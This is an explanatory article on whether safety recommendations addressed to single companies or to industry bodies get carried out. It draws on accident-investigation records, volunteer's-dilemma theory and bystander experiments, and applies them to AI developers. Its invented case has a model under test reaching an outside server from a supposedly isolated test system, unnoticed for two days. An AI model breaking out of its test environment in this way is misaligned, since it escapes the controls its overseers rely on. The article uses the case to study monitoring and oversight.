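# Safety recommendations to the AI industry and to single AI companies: which are carried out

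## Who a safety recommendation is addressed to, and what counts as uptake

A safety recommendation is a proposal for a particular action that an investigator, a government or an expert body sends to a named recipient to prevent a harm or its recurrence. Accident investigators in aviation, rail, shipping and the chemical industry have issued them for decades, usually at the end of a report on a crash or an explosion, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now receive them too. The recipient may be the one company where something went wrong, or a body that represents many companies, such as a trade association. When it is such a body, each company still has to adopt the advice itself, and it is an open question whether companies do so or each leaves it to the others. Direct evidence from AI is recent and thin, so much of what anyone can say about uptake there comes from industries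 with longer records.

### The recommendation and its addressee

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigations, defines a safety recommendation as a proposal that an investigation authority makes to prevent accidents and incidents, based on an investigation or other sources such as safety studies. The recommendation must not create a presumption of blame. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) defines the term more tightly in *Board Order 022*, as "a specific and measurable course of action directed to a specific party". If the action isn't measurable, nobody can tell afterwards whether the party did what the board wanted.

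In European aviation, the organisation that receives a safety recommendation, its addressee, must reply but doesn't have to carry it out. Within 90 days it must tell the investigators what it has done or plans to do, or explain why it is doing nothing, and the investigators then have 60 days to judge the reply. UK legislation has a similar rule with the same 90-day limit. The CSB also describes its recommendations as not mandatory. Investigators therefore rely on persuasion, and they choose addressees with some care. At Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), a committee checks whether each draft is addressed to the organisation best placed to act, according to AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation?* (2018). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) writes to the organisation "best able to address the safety issue", according to its *Safety Recommendations Data Field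 Descriptions*. European states proposed a similar rule in *Issuing Safety Recommendations* (2008), a working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel. Under their proposal, each recommendation would name a specific addressee, which would be the first body that ought to act. The CSB allows only one recipient for each recommendation.

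These rules are all meant to make somebody answerable, and a trade association can satisfy every one of them. It is a specific party and may well be the body best placed to reach several hundred firms at once. The NTSB's database has separate categories for associations and private industry. But it is the association's member firms that fly the aircraft or run the chemical plants, and none of them has received a recommendation letter. A collective addressee is one that, like a trade association, represents many firms or sets guidance for them.

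### What power a collective addressee has over a firm

Trade associations represent an industry, mainly to governments and the public, and depend on their members' dues. An association can write an industry code (a set of practices that it asks or requires members to follow), make the code a condition of membership and expel firms that ignore it. Expulsion is its strongest sanction, but the association loses the firm's dues and the firm remains free to carry on as before, so the threat is weaker than it appears. Much of what associations produce in response to investigators is advice and training that members may ignore without penalty.

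An information-sharing forum lets competitors warn one another about dangers. An AI example is the voluntary agreement among six developers in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. A forum could exclude a firm from the exchange, but it has good reason not to police its members, since firms that fear punishment stop sharing.

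Standards bodies write technical specifications but usually can't enforce them. The US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) states in a notice attached to its standards that it has "no power" to enforce compliance and does not certify, test or inspect products. A standard gains force when a legislature copies it into law, when a court treats it as the measure of reasonable care, or when customers demand a certificate from an independent auditor. Losing that certificate can hurt a firm, even if the committee that wrote the standard plays no part.

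Companies that sign a joint public pledge form the loosest kind of collective. As a group, they may have no office, staff or address. An investigator who wants to recommend something to the signatories has to write to each of them or to whoever brought them together. The only sanction is publicity, since outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the pledge and publish the result.

A regulator also stands between the investigator and the firm, but it differs from the collective addressees because it can compel the firm to act. The European working paper advised investigators to formally address recommendations to regulators too, even where somebody else has to act, because that strengthens the follow-up.

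### Five steps from letter to safety

Uptake is how far a recommendation has been carried into effect. It has five steps:

1. Reply: the addressee answers and announces what it will do.
2. Collective output: the association, forum or standards body publishes guidance, a training course or a standard.
3. Adoption: a firm makes the guidance its own policy.
4. Practice: the firm's staff do what the policy requires, on ordinary days as well as on the day of an inspection.
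5. Effect: the harm becomes rarer or less severe.

When a recommendation goes straight to a firm, no collective output is needed, and the firm itself replies, changes its policy and trains its people. A recommendation to a collective body requires an extra handover, which is awkward because the body can reply but must rely on firms to change their policies and train their people.

Most published figures cover a single step. The AAIB states that its "adequate" rating applies only to the response and does not mean that the addressee has completed the work. For recommendations made before 2019, even a closed file does not show that anyone acted. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) annual review for 2023 charts correspondence, namely the replies that the agency sent and the ratings that investigators gave them.

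American closure statuses, the formal verdicts on whether an addressee has met a recommendation, show more about uptake, but how much depends on the evidence behind them. The CSB accepts official statements, copies of policies and procedures, photographs of changes and external audits. A copy of a policy proves only that the policy was adopted, while an audit may prove that it is followed. When a recommendation has several recipients, the NTSB bases the overall status on the most common status among those still open, so a recommendation can be marked "acceptable" overall even if one recipient disagrees and another has not answered.

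When a recommendation is addressed to an association, the evidence of uptake is often what the association itself produces. After a crash in Alaska in August 2010, the NTSB recommended educating pilots about briefing their passengers on emergency procedures and survival gear. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) responded through its Air Safety Institute with a video and a briefing card, and the NTSB's chair praised AOPA for "embracing not only the letter, but the spirit" of the recommendation. That seems a fair judgment of AOPA's response, but it doesn't show how many pilots now brief their passengers.

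A trade association can do everything investigators ask of it without anyone counting how many drivers follow the advice, so a closed recommendation is weak evidence that practice has changed. In July 2019 the NTSB closed, as acceptable, a recommendation to the National Limousine Association about seat-belt briefings for passengers. Insurance Journal's *NTSB Calls for National Safety Standards for Limousines Following New York Crash* (2019) reported that by October the NTSB was writing to the association again, asking it to educate its members. The NTSB also wrote to the federal road-safety regulator and the state transportation department. These recommendations followed an October 2018 crash at Schoharie, New York, in which the NTSB had identified problems with seats, belts and passengers' use of belts. Because the crash happened before the earlier recommendation was closed, it does not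 prove that the earlier advice had failed.

### One finding, three letters

In an invented case, an AI company tests new models on machines that are supposed to have no internet access. During one test a model connects to an outside server, and nobody notices for two days because the company does not monitor traffic leaving its test systems. An independent review identifies the gap. The reviewers could address their recommendation to the company, to an industry forum it belongs to, or to a regulator.

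| Addressee | Text of the recommendation | What would count as "done" | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | "Monitor all outbound network traffic from every test system, and alert the security team to any connection outside the approved list." | The company produces its policy, its system settings and the record of a drill in which a tester opened a forbidden connection and the alert reached the engineer on duty. | Whether other developers have the same gap |
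| The industry forum | "Publish guidance for your members on monitoring outbound network traffic from test systems." | The forum publishes the guidance. | Whether any member has adopted it, and whether anyone reads the alerts |
| The regulator | "Require all developers of the most capable models to monitor outbound network traffic from test systems, and inspect them for it." | A binding rule takes effect and inspections begin. | Whether firms comply between inspections, and whether the rule reaches systems already in use |

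The forum has by far the easiest task, and its success provides the least information about any test system. The reviewers could also ask it to "report within a year, member by member, who has put the guidance into effect". Publishing the guidance would then not be enough to close the file, and each firm would have to answer for itself. A forum might well refuse, but its refusal would at least be on record.

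The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*, a collection of recommendations the board regards as successes, contains real counterparts to all three letters. After a seaplane crash in Washington state killed ten people in 2022, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, revised its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace a small lock ring whenever they repair or dismantle the part it secures. The NTSB closed three recommendations to the company in April 2026. The National Agricultural Aviation Association updated its guidelines for crop-dusting pilots and set up online training, and the board judged that this went beyond what it had recommended. In February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, issued a final rule requiring cockpit voice recorders in newly built aircraft to keep 25 hours of sound instead of two.

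Each of these has a weakness. The FAA took about eight years to issue its rule, which exempts aircraft already in service; by the agency's earlier estimates, a wider requirement could have affected about 13,500 of them. The crop-dusting association produced good material, but pilots are free to ignore it. De Havilland Canada is a single company, but the mechanics who have to replace the ring mostly work for the airlines and operators that bought the aircraft. A letter to a manufacturer about its manual, like a letter to an association, can therefore depend on people who don't work for the addressee. Writing directly to a company is a short route only when its own staff are the people who must change, as in the monitoring case.

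### Two rival hypotheses

One view is that addressing a recommendation to a whole industry spreads the lesson to firms that have had no accident. A crash or a leak reveals a weakness that is seldom peculiar to one company, and a letter to that company fixes it only there. The company may not even need the letter, since the AAIB prefers those involved to act during the investigation so that no recommendation is necessary, and a firm that has just had a disaster has many other reasons to change. On this view, the recommendation mainly benefits the other firms. The CSB applies this reasoning in its order, which gives priority to changes in law, regulation, voluntary standards and industry practice "because of their national impact".

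The opposing view is that a recommendation addressed to firms collectively leaves no single firm answerable. Psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility when each party is less ready to act because others could act instead. A member firm can assume that the guidance is meant for less careful competitors, or that the association is dealing with the problem. No investigator writes to the firm, and it never has to explain within 90 days why it has done nothing. It can also free-ride, avoiding the cost of the change while sharing in the industry's better reputation. The file on the recommendation closes once the association publishes its guidance.

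Some of the disagreement comes from making different comparisons. Suppose an industry has *n* firms, a letter to one firm succeeds with probability *p*, and guidance from the industry association changes a share *q* of all members. One letter to the firm that had the accident changes *p* firms on average, and the guidance changes *qn*. If *p* is 0.9, the guidance does better in an industry of 100 firms as soon as it changes one member in a hundred, but in an industry of six it has to change more than 15 per cent. The investigator could also write to all *n* firms separately, which would change *pn* firms. The guidance would then do better only if *q* were greater than *p*, which here means more than 90 per cent of members following it. *p* would probably be lower for firms that had no accident, since they can object that the problem is not theirs. Still, where an industry has only a handful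 of leading companies, as AI does, writing to each one takes very little effort, so the fair comparison is between the guidance and separate letters to every firm.

Testing the two views requires checking how each firm that had no accident worked before and after the guidance appeared. The association's replies and publications don't help, because a polite answer and some publication would be expected under either view. If the lesson spreads, firms in the association that had no accident should change, and change more than similar firms outside it. The comparison with outsiders is necessary because news of a disaster may lead all firms to change, even without a letter. If responsibility diffuses, the firm that had the accident will change and the rest of the association will stay roughly as it was, while firms that receive their own letters will do better. Investigators also choose the addressee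 to suit the problem, sending a recommendation about a faulty part to its manufacturer and one about a bad habit among pilots to an association, so a simple comparison of success rates would compare different tasks.

Business aviation has come close to producing the right data. A jet crashed in Massachusetts after its pilots failed to remove the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. The crew had skipped the complete control check on 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs. The NTSB recommended that the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) find out how often crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance with Manufacturer-Required Flight Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) used recorded flight data and reported that crews had not made a full check on 17.66 per cent of 143,756 flights. The Flight Safety Foundation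 noted that the flights came from 379 aircraft and published the monthly rates for 2013 to 2015.

Very few recommendations to an association yield such a measurement of practice across many operators. But the analysts worked with de-identified data, AIN (2016) reported, so nobody could use the results to hold a single operator to account. The series also ends in December 2015, nine months before the NBAA released its findings, so it is a baseline. The same count for the years after 2016, with at least the analysts knowing the operators' identities, could show whether crews who had never had an accident began to check their controls.

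## Theory and experiments on shared responsibility

Whether a firm acts on a shared recommendation or leaves it to its competitors depends on what the change costs, what the firm gains from it and what it expects the others to do. Social scientists have modelled this kind of choice since the 1960s, and psychologists have studied it in laboratory experiments for about as long.

### The volunteer's dilemma

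*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes the case where one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group. Suppose six AI companies seal off their test systems with the same free software, which has a flaw. One company could repair it for £2 million, and all six could then use the repair, which would be worth £10 million to each. Each company would rather pay for the repair than go without it, but would most like a competitor to pay.

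In general, each of *N* parties gains a benefit *b* if anyone acts, and whoever acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The parties decide at the same time and can't communicate. If everyone knows that one particular party will act, no one has a reason to act differently, because that party does better by acting than if no one acts, and the others gain nothing by acting too. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, counts *N* such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer. The parties' difficulty is settling on one of them, and addressing a recommendation to a single company can resolve it.

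Without a named volunteer, the usual solution is an equilibrium in which all parties behave alike and each stays passive with the same probability *q*. This can last only if acting and staying passive pay equally well, since otherwise everyone would choose the better option. Acting brings *b* − *c* for certain. Staying passive brings *b* unless the other *N* − 1 parties are all passive too, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). Setting the two equal gives

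*q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1))

and the probability that nobody acts is

*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

In the software example, *c*/*b* is 0.2. A company that was the only user would always repair the flaw. With two companies, each stays passive 20 per cent of the time, and the flaw remains 4 per cent of the time. With six, these figures rise to about 72 and 14.5 per cent. With a hundred, each company almost never acts, and the flaw remains nearly 20 per cent of the time.

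At this repair cost, the chance that no company fixes the flaw never exceeds 20 per cent, however many companies join. This is because, at every group size, a company is indifferent between acting and waiting only when there is a 20 per cent chance that all the others will stay passive. The average number of companies that act stays between 1.6 and 1.7 from two companies to a hundred. The cost of the repair matters far more than the number of companies. If the repair cost £8 million, two companies would leave the flaw in place 64 per cent of the time, and six would do so 77 per cent of the time.

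Of the five steps of uptake, collective output is most like this game. A forum needs only one or two members to draft guidance on monitoring test systems, and the rest can use the text without helping to write it. Adoption is different because each company's monitoring covers only its own network.

### When every firm has to comply

Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described other rules. Under a best-shot rule, the largest single contribution determines the result, as in the software example, where one good repair serves everyone. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines it. For example, if owners each maintain their own stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch limits how well the wall keeps water out.

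Some AI precautions may be only as effective as the least secure company. If six companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to break into only one of them. If each company protects its model with probability 0.9, and the companies succeed or fail independently, all six models are protected with probability 0.9^6, or 53 per cent, so even this high rate of compliance would leave the public exposed almost half the time.

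Firms have less reason to free-ride in a weakest-link task, though, because a firm that holds back also spoils the result for itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding in weakest-link tasks and the most in best-shot tasks. Their experiments, in which people contributed in turn, strongly confirmed this.

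Firms may instead fail to comply because they lose confidence in one another. A firm's precaution is useful only if every other firm takes it too. With *c*/*b* at 0.2 and six firms, complying is worthwhile only if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that all five others will comply, which means that each of them must comply with a probability above about 72 per cent. An association could help by reporting which members have complied, since a firm needs to know this before deciding whether to comply itself.

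Many recommendations fit neither rule. A company that monitors traffic from its test systems reduces the danger from those systems whatever its competitors do, so each company that starts monitoring makes some difference. For such recommendations, the number of companies that adopt them is a reasonable measure of success.

### One letter, one set of guidance or six letters

The earlier comparison of a letter to one firm with guidance for many gave each route a single probability. Splitting each route into steps shows where it can fail. The probabilities here are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for AI companies.

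Suppose one of six firms has had an accident. If investigators write to it directly, it adopts the recommendation with probability 0.7, and its staff then follow the new policy with probability 0.7, so the recommendation is carried out with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If investigators write to the firms' forum instead, the forum publishes guidance with probability 0.9, each firm adopts the guidance with probability 0.6, and its staff follow it with probability 0.7. Each firm then carries out the recommendation with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38, and on average 2.3 of the six firms do so. Investigators could also send each of the six firms its own letter. The table is for the case where firms decide independently once they have the letter or the guidance, and a letter works equally well at every firm.

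| Result | Letter to the accident firm | Guidance through the forum | Letters to all six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that change practice | 0.49 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Chance that the accident firm changes | 49% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance that at least one firm changes | 49% | 87% | 98% |
| Chance that all six firms change | 0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The guidance is put into practice by far more firms on average than the single letter, and this would be true even if the letter never failed. For the single letter to do better, adoption of the guidance would have to fall from 60 per cent to below 13 per cent. Even if diffusion of responsibility cut adoption to about 28 per cent, the rate of volunteering in the six-party dilemma, the guidance would still be put into practice by one firm on average, so a single letter would not be the better choice.

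The letter does better than the guidance if the danger is concentrated in the firm that had the accident. If that firm accounts for a share *s* of the industry's risk, and the recommended change removes the risk at any firm that adopts it, the letter removes 0.49*s* of the risk on average and the guidance removes 0.38. The letter therefore does better if *s* is above 77 per cent. This could be true of a fault in one company's unusual equipment, but it is hard to believe of a gap in monitoring that any developer might have. The letter also does better in a weakest-link task if the other five firms already comply, because then only the accident firm's behaviour matters.

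Six separate letters do better than the guidance in every row. Firms that haven't had an accident may respond less readily. But if the firm that had the accident still has a 70 per cent chance of adopting the recommendation, the letters do better on average as long as each of the other five has a chance above 51 per cent. That isn't very demanding, since the example has 60 per cent of firms adopting mere guidance. Writing to every firm also removes the 10 per cent chance that the forum publishes nothing and all six firms miss the recommendation.

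If the task is a weakest-link one and all six firms still have to change, none of these options works well. Even six letters succeed only 1.4 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of success, each firm would have to be about 98 per cent likely to follow through, and investigators who can only persuade are unlikely to achieve that. A binding rule with inspections would be the obvious thing to try.

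### Free riding, many hands, clubs and reputation

The example assumes a probability of adoption, and there are several theories of what raises or lowers it. The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument that large groups do too little for their common good. *Let George Do It* quotes his 1965 conclusion that the larger a group is, "the further it will fall short" of the best supply of a collective good. Each member bears the whole burden of its own contribution but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it does too little and hopes that the others will do more.

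Olson allowed for exceptions. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the good to pay for it alone, and a large group can reward contributors with something they can't get elsewhere. On his account, a forum of six developers would probably do better than an association of several hundred chemical manufacturers, and the developer with the most at stake would probably do more than its share. Members would also probably follow guidance more often if it earned them a private advantage such as cheaper insurance.

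The political theorist Dennis Thompson described another difficulty in 1980, "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the outcome. The difficulty remains even if acting would have taken very little effort, because nobody can trace the failure to one person afterwards. It also exists inside companies. A letter to an AI developer may pass through the security, research and legal departments, each of which may assume that another is dealing with it. If Thompson is right, companies should carry out recommendations most often when the letter names the official who has to answer, and a letter to "the company" may work only modestly better than guidance to a forum.

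The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary industry programmes as clubs, whose members pay for required improvements and gain a reputation that outsiders don't share. This gives firms a reason to comply even in a large industry, provided that customers or regulators value the reputation and the club can detect members that break its rules. If it can't detect them, firms can enjoy the reputation without paying for the improvements, and those with poor practices have the most to gain from joining. Researchers have since looked for this problem, known as adverse selection, in real industry codes. Club theory predicts good uptake where members face audits and can lose their membership, and poor uptake where they only have to sign. It gives less reason than Olson's account to expect good uptake in a small forum that never checks its members.

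Another argument is that companies have a reason to worry about their competitors' safety when the public cannot tell them apart, because an accident at one could lead governments to restrict all of them. The usual example is the institute that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. If the argument is right, companies will carry out safety recommendations when an accident at any one of them would hurt them all and they can see and penalise one another's failings.

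However, policing competitors is itself a volunteer's dilemma. It takes effort and benefits the whole industry, so each firm would prefer that another firm confront a laggard. Firms that share a reputation also have a reason to keep quiet, since publicly exposing a competitor's weakness may damage the firm that exposes it.

### Bystanders who could not see one another

Psychologists began studying shared responsibility after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched and done nothing, though later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses might itself explain why a witness failed to act.

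They recruited 72 students for what they described as a discussion of college life. Each student sat alone in a room and listened over an intercom to recorded voices presented as the other participants. One voice mentioned being prone to seizures and later appeared to have one, stammering, choking and asking for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't find out what anybody else was doing. The experimenters varied the number of people who seemed to be listening and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

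| People who seemed to hear the seizure, including the student | Students who reported it before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one person in such a group reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses a formula from Darley and Latané. If each of *n* people reports with probability *P*, at least one does so with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. By the end of the seizure, the larger number of witnesses had almost exactly offset each one's lower probability of reporting, but at first it had not. After 45 seconds, a victim with one witness had about a 50 per cent chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had no chance.

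One report is enough to help someone having a seizure, but when every firm has to carry out a recommendation, the relevant figure is the 31 per cent of witnesses who reported in time. Five such witnesses would make about 1.6 reports, more than one witness could make, but roughly two thirds of them would have done nothing in time.

The students' own accounts were unreliable. Those in the larger groups knew that others were listening but told the experimenters that this had made no difference to them. Many of those who failed to report the emergency had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided when the experiment ended. If company managers are like these students, asking them whether they left a recommendation to their competitors won't reveal much. An investigator would need to look at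 what the company did and when.

The bystander effect has held up reasonably well. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The reduction was smaller when people perceived danger and when the bystanders weren't strangers to each other. Both conditions may apply to competitors after a serious accident in their industry, but they would apply less to a recommendation about a weakness that hasn't yet hurt anybody.

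### When more bystanders mean more help

Filmed street conflicts appear to show the opposite of the laboratory result. *Would I be Helped?* (2019), by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined 219 surveillance recordings from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9 per cent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.18).

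These findings are about the victim's chances of getting help, whereas the bystander effect is about what each witness does. The recordings had 16.3 bystanders on average, of whom 3.8, or about 23 per cent, intervened. That is encouraging for the victim but much less so as a rate of compliance. Philpot and colleagues state that their study doesn't test whether a person is less likely to help when others are present than when alone. Their recordings had no sound and came mostly from nightlife and business districts, and the researchers could not vary the number of bystanders as an experimenter would.

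*The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which one participant lost money steadily until another paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. When only one person could help, most helped immediately. With two potential helpers, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer still. Each potential helper was also less likely to help at all in the larger groups, yet the participants who needed help received it sooner and more often.

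Campos-Mercade attributes this to differences between people. About 30 per cent of the participants never helped, and larger groups were less likely to consist entirely of such people. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people could give away money. Each person gave less when others could also give, but the recipient ended up better off.

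The delay in Campos-Mercade's experiment suggests that people were willing to help but hoped someone else would do it first. Doubt about the emergency couldn't explain the delay, because everybody could see exactly how much the victim was losing. A person who felt less responsible might decline to help, but would have no particular reason to help later. Companies can likewise wait for others to act first on a forum's guidance, and a deadline for each company's reply would limit how long they could wait.

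### E-mails to one person or to many

The experiment closest to the choice between addressing an industry and addressing a single company used e-mail. Greg Barron, a researcher, needed an address and knew two people he could ask. He told Swearingen (2004) in an interview that a single message to both would have been the most efficient, but he and his colleague Eldad Yechiam suspected that two separate messages would work better, because each recipient of a shared message could assume that the other would answer. Barron and Yechiam tested this in 2002 with requests from a fictitious person called Sarah Feldman. People who appeared to be the only recipient sent more replies, and better ones, than people who could see that the message had gone to a group.

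Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) varied the number more widely, showing each recipient 0, 1, 14 or 49 other addresses. Recipients who saw many other addresses replied less often, but the drop was not proportional to the number of addresses.

These experiments resemble a safety recommendation more closely than a seizure does. The request arrives in writing, nobody is in immediate danger, and the sender can choose between one message for everyone and a separate message for each person. Separate messages get more replies. But answering a stranger's question takes a minute or two and completes the task, while a company's reply to an investigator is only the first of the five steps.

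### Larger groups in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, the economists Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested the dilemma with real payments, in groups of 2 to 12 people who played the game twenty times. People in larger groups volunteered less, as the formula predicts, but contrary to the formula, the larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often. The researchers could account for this by assuming that people make random errors and differ in their general willingness to volunteer.

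Kopányi-Peuker tested groups of up to about 100 people. She told 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia how large their group was and had each of them decide once whether to volunteer. Everybody in a group received €10 if at least one person volunteered, and each volunteer paid either €5 or €8.

| Group size | Volunteers when the cost was €5 | Volunteers when the cost was €8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% |
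| 15 | 20% | 11% |
| 39 | 23% | 23% |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% |

For groups of three at the lower cost, the formula predicts that 30 per cent of people will volunteer, which is almost exactly what she observed. For the group of about 100, it predicts less than 1 per cent, but about a fifth volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer, while only 67 per cent of the groups of three had one at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher. People were somewhat less willing to volunteer in groups of 15 than in groups of three, but their willingness did not decline steadily beyond that size. The evidence for the largest sizes is thin, since she had only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

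A much larger test used ordinary paid work. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people through an online marketplace to rate comments for hate speech. After the first round, they offered each worker a second. If at least one member of a team agreed, everyone in the team received a bonus of €0.90. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, with no significant difference between teams of 3, 30 and 300.

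About 93 per cent of the workers correctly recalled the size of their team. They also responded to incentives, as 68 per cent took the second round when their bonus depended only on their own choice, compared with 27 per cent when there was no bonus. Sharing the task with a team lowered volunteering by about 15 percentage points, whether a worker had two teammates or 299. If companies behaved this way, responsibility would be diffused nearly as much in a forum of six as in an association of several hundred, contrary to what Olson's theory suggests.

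Workers who thought a teammate was likely to volunteer were more likely to volunteer too, although a purely self-interested worker would have been less likely to. When Hillenbrand and colleagues made clear in a further experiment that the second round had no purpose beyond the money, larger teams did reduce volunteering. These findings suggest that an association's guidance would work better if it explained the danger and showed that other members were acting. However, the researchers observed the workers' beliefs about their teammates but did not manipulate them.

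### From people to companies

None of the participants in these experiments was a company. A student who heard someone having a seizure had seconds to decide whether to help and couldn't consult anybody. A firm has months, and can ask its lawyers, its insurer and the trade association what other members are doing. It will also deal with the same competitors and regulators again, so it may face consequences later for doing nothing. Most of these differences should make firms coordinate better than students do.

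Other differences suggest the opposite. The online worker gave up perhaps 15 minutes, while an AI company may have to delay a product that its competitors will release on time. Investigators usually see only what a company chooses to show them, but an experimenter knows whether someone volunteered. In most of the experiments one volunteer solved the whole problem, so the results are least informative about recommendations that every firm has to carry out.

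The e-mail experiments are more informative about the people who handle recommendations inside a firm. A safety manager who receives a circular addressed to all members is much like someone who receives Sarah Feldman's e-mail along with a group of strangers. A letter that names the manager and sets a date for a reply is harder to leave to somebody else. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect more replies to individual letters, but they do not measure how much more often firms would change their practice.

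To test whether individual letters work better than a circular, an association could send letters to a random half of its members and the circular to the rest, then have inspectors check both groups a year later. In the worked example, guidance changes practice in 42 per cent of firms once it exists, and a letter does so in 49 per cent. The association would need about 800 firms in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual standard of significance. There aren't nearly enough companies building the most capable AI models for such a trial.

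## What accident investigators' records show about addressees

Two American accident investigators, the NTSB and the CSB, publish what became of each recommendation they have sent, though they can't randomise their recommendations. The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 since 1967, according to its *Safety Recommendations*, and the CSB has issued just over 1,000. Their records include hundreds of verdicts on companies and their associations.

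### From draft to verdict

At the CSB, accident investigators draft recommendations with a separate Office of Recommendations. Each recommendation must follow from something the investigation found. The CSB expects the intended recipient to discuss the wording in confidence with CSB staff before the Board's members vote to issue it. The chair then writes to the recipient and asks for a plan, a timetable and the name of an employee who will handle it.

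If 90 days pass without a reply, CSB staff send a reminder. If there is still no reply after 270 days, they propose that the Board mark the response as unacceptable. They contact each recipient at least once a year while the file is open. Once they have the evidence they need, they have 270 days to write an evaluation, and they must warn the recipient if they intend to propose marking the response as unacceptable. The Board's members then vote, either at a public meeting or separately in writing. The CSB wants recipients to carry out recommendations within three to five years, although it allows regulators longer.

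The NTSB works in much the same way. According to its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB may address a recommendation to an organisation because of that organisation's direct role in transport, its legal authority or its "significant influence over others in the industry". A trade association usually qualifies only through its influence. The NTSB asks for a reply within 90 days, or 30 if urgent, and for an update at least once a year. Staff evaluate the reply and the Board's members approve the evaluation. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years.

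The two boards use nearly the same verdicts, going by the CSB's order and NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| What happened | NTSB verdict | CSB verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient did more than the board wanted | Closed – Exceeds Recommended Action | Closed – Exceeds Recommended Action |
| The recipient did what the board recommended | Closed – Acceptable Action | Closed – Acceptable Action |
| The recipient met the aim in another way | Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | Closed – Acceptable Alternative Action |
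| The recipient refused or took too long | Closed – Unacceptable Action | Closed – Unacceptable Action/No Response Received |
| The recipient never replied | Closed – Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | Closed – Unacceptable Action/No Response Received |
| The recipient persuaded the board that it was right to reject the recommendation | Closed – Reconsidered | Closed – Reconsidered/Superseded |
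| Events overtook the recommendation, for example because the company went out of business | Closed – No Longer Applicable | Closed – No Longer Applicable |

Open recommendations are also graded. "Open – Acceptable Response" means that the recipient has promised something that would satisfy the board, and a recommendation can keep this grade for years. After a fire at a petroleum-products plant in Texas, the CSB recommended in 2003 that the International Code Council, which writes model building and fire codes, revise its fire code. CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* still listed that recommendation and a 2008 one to the same body as open with an acceptable response in 2026. Neither counts as a failure in a rate that covers only closed recommendations.

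Boards can also close a recommendation that the addressee did not carry out. If a board wrote to the wrong organisation, it can close the recommendation as "reconsidered". The CSB can record an "acceptable alternative" when somebody other than the addressee did the work.

### Who has to answer

Section 1135 of Title 49 of the US Code requires the Transportation Department to answer the NTSB's safety recommendations by a deadline. In European aviation, Regulation 996/2010 gives every addressee 90 days to answer, whether it is a public authority, a manufacturer or an association.

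Private recipients in the United States have no comparable duty to reply. The NTSB tells them that it "can only make recommendations", and the CSB gives a recommendation a worse label if the recipient doesn't respond within 270 days. Companies and trade associations are equally free not to reply, and the boards' files contain examples of each doing so.

### Overall rates

For years the NTSB published an acceptance rate, which was 82.2 per cent in January 2009. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* (2009) shows that it stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent from 1988 to 2008. A rate that steady is almost certainly cumulative since 1967, so a single bad year would barely change it.

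According to AIN's *NTSB* (2007), recipients had implemented 82 per cent of more than 12,100 recommendations, while 989 were still open. It is also uncertain whether the 82 per cent is a share of all the recommendations the board had issued or only of the closed ones. If it is a share of all of them, recipients had carried out about 89 per cent of the closed ones.

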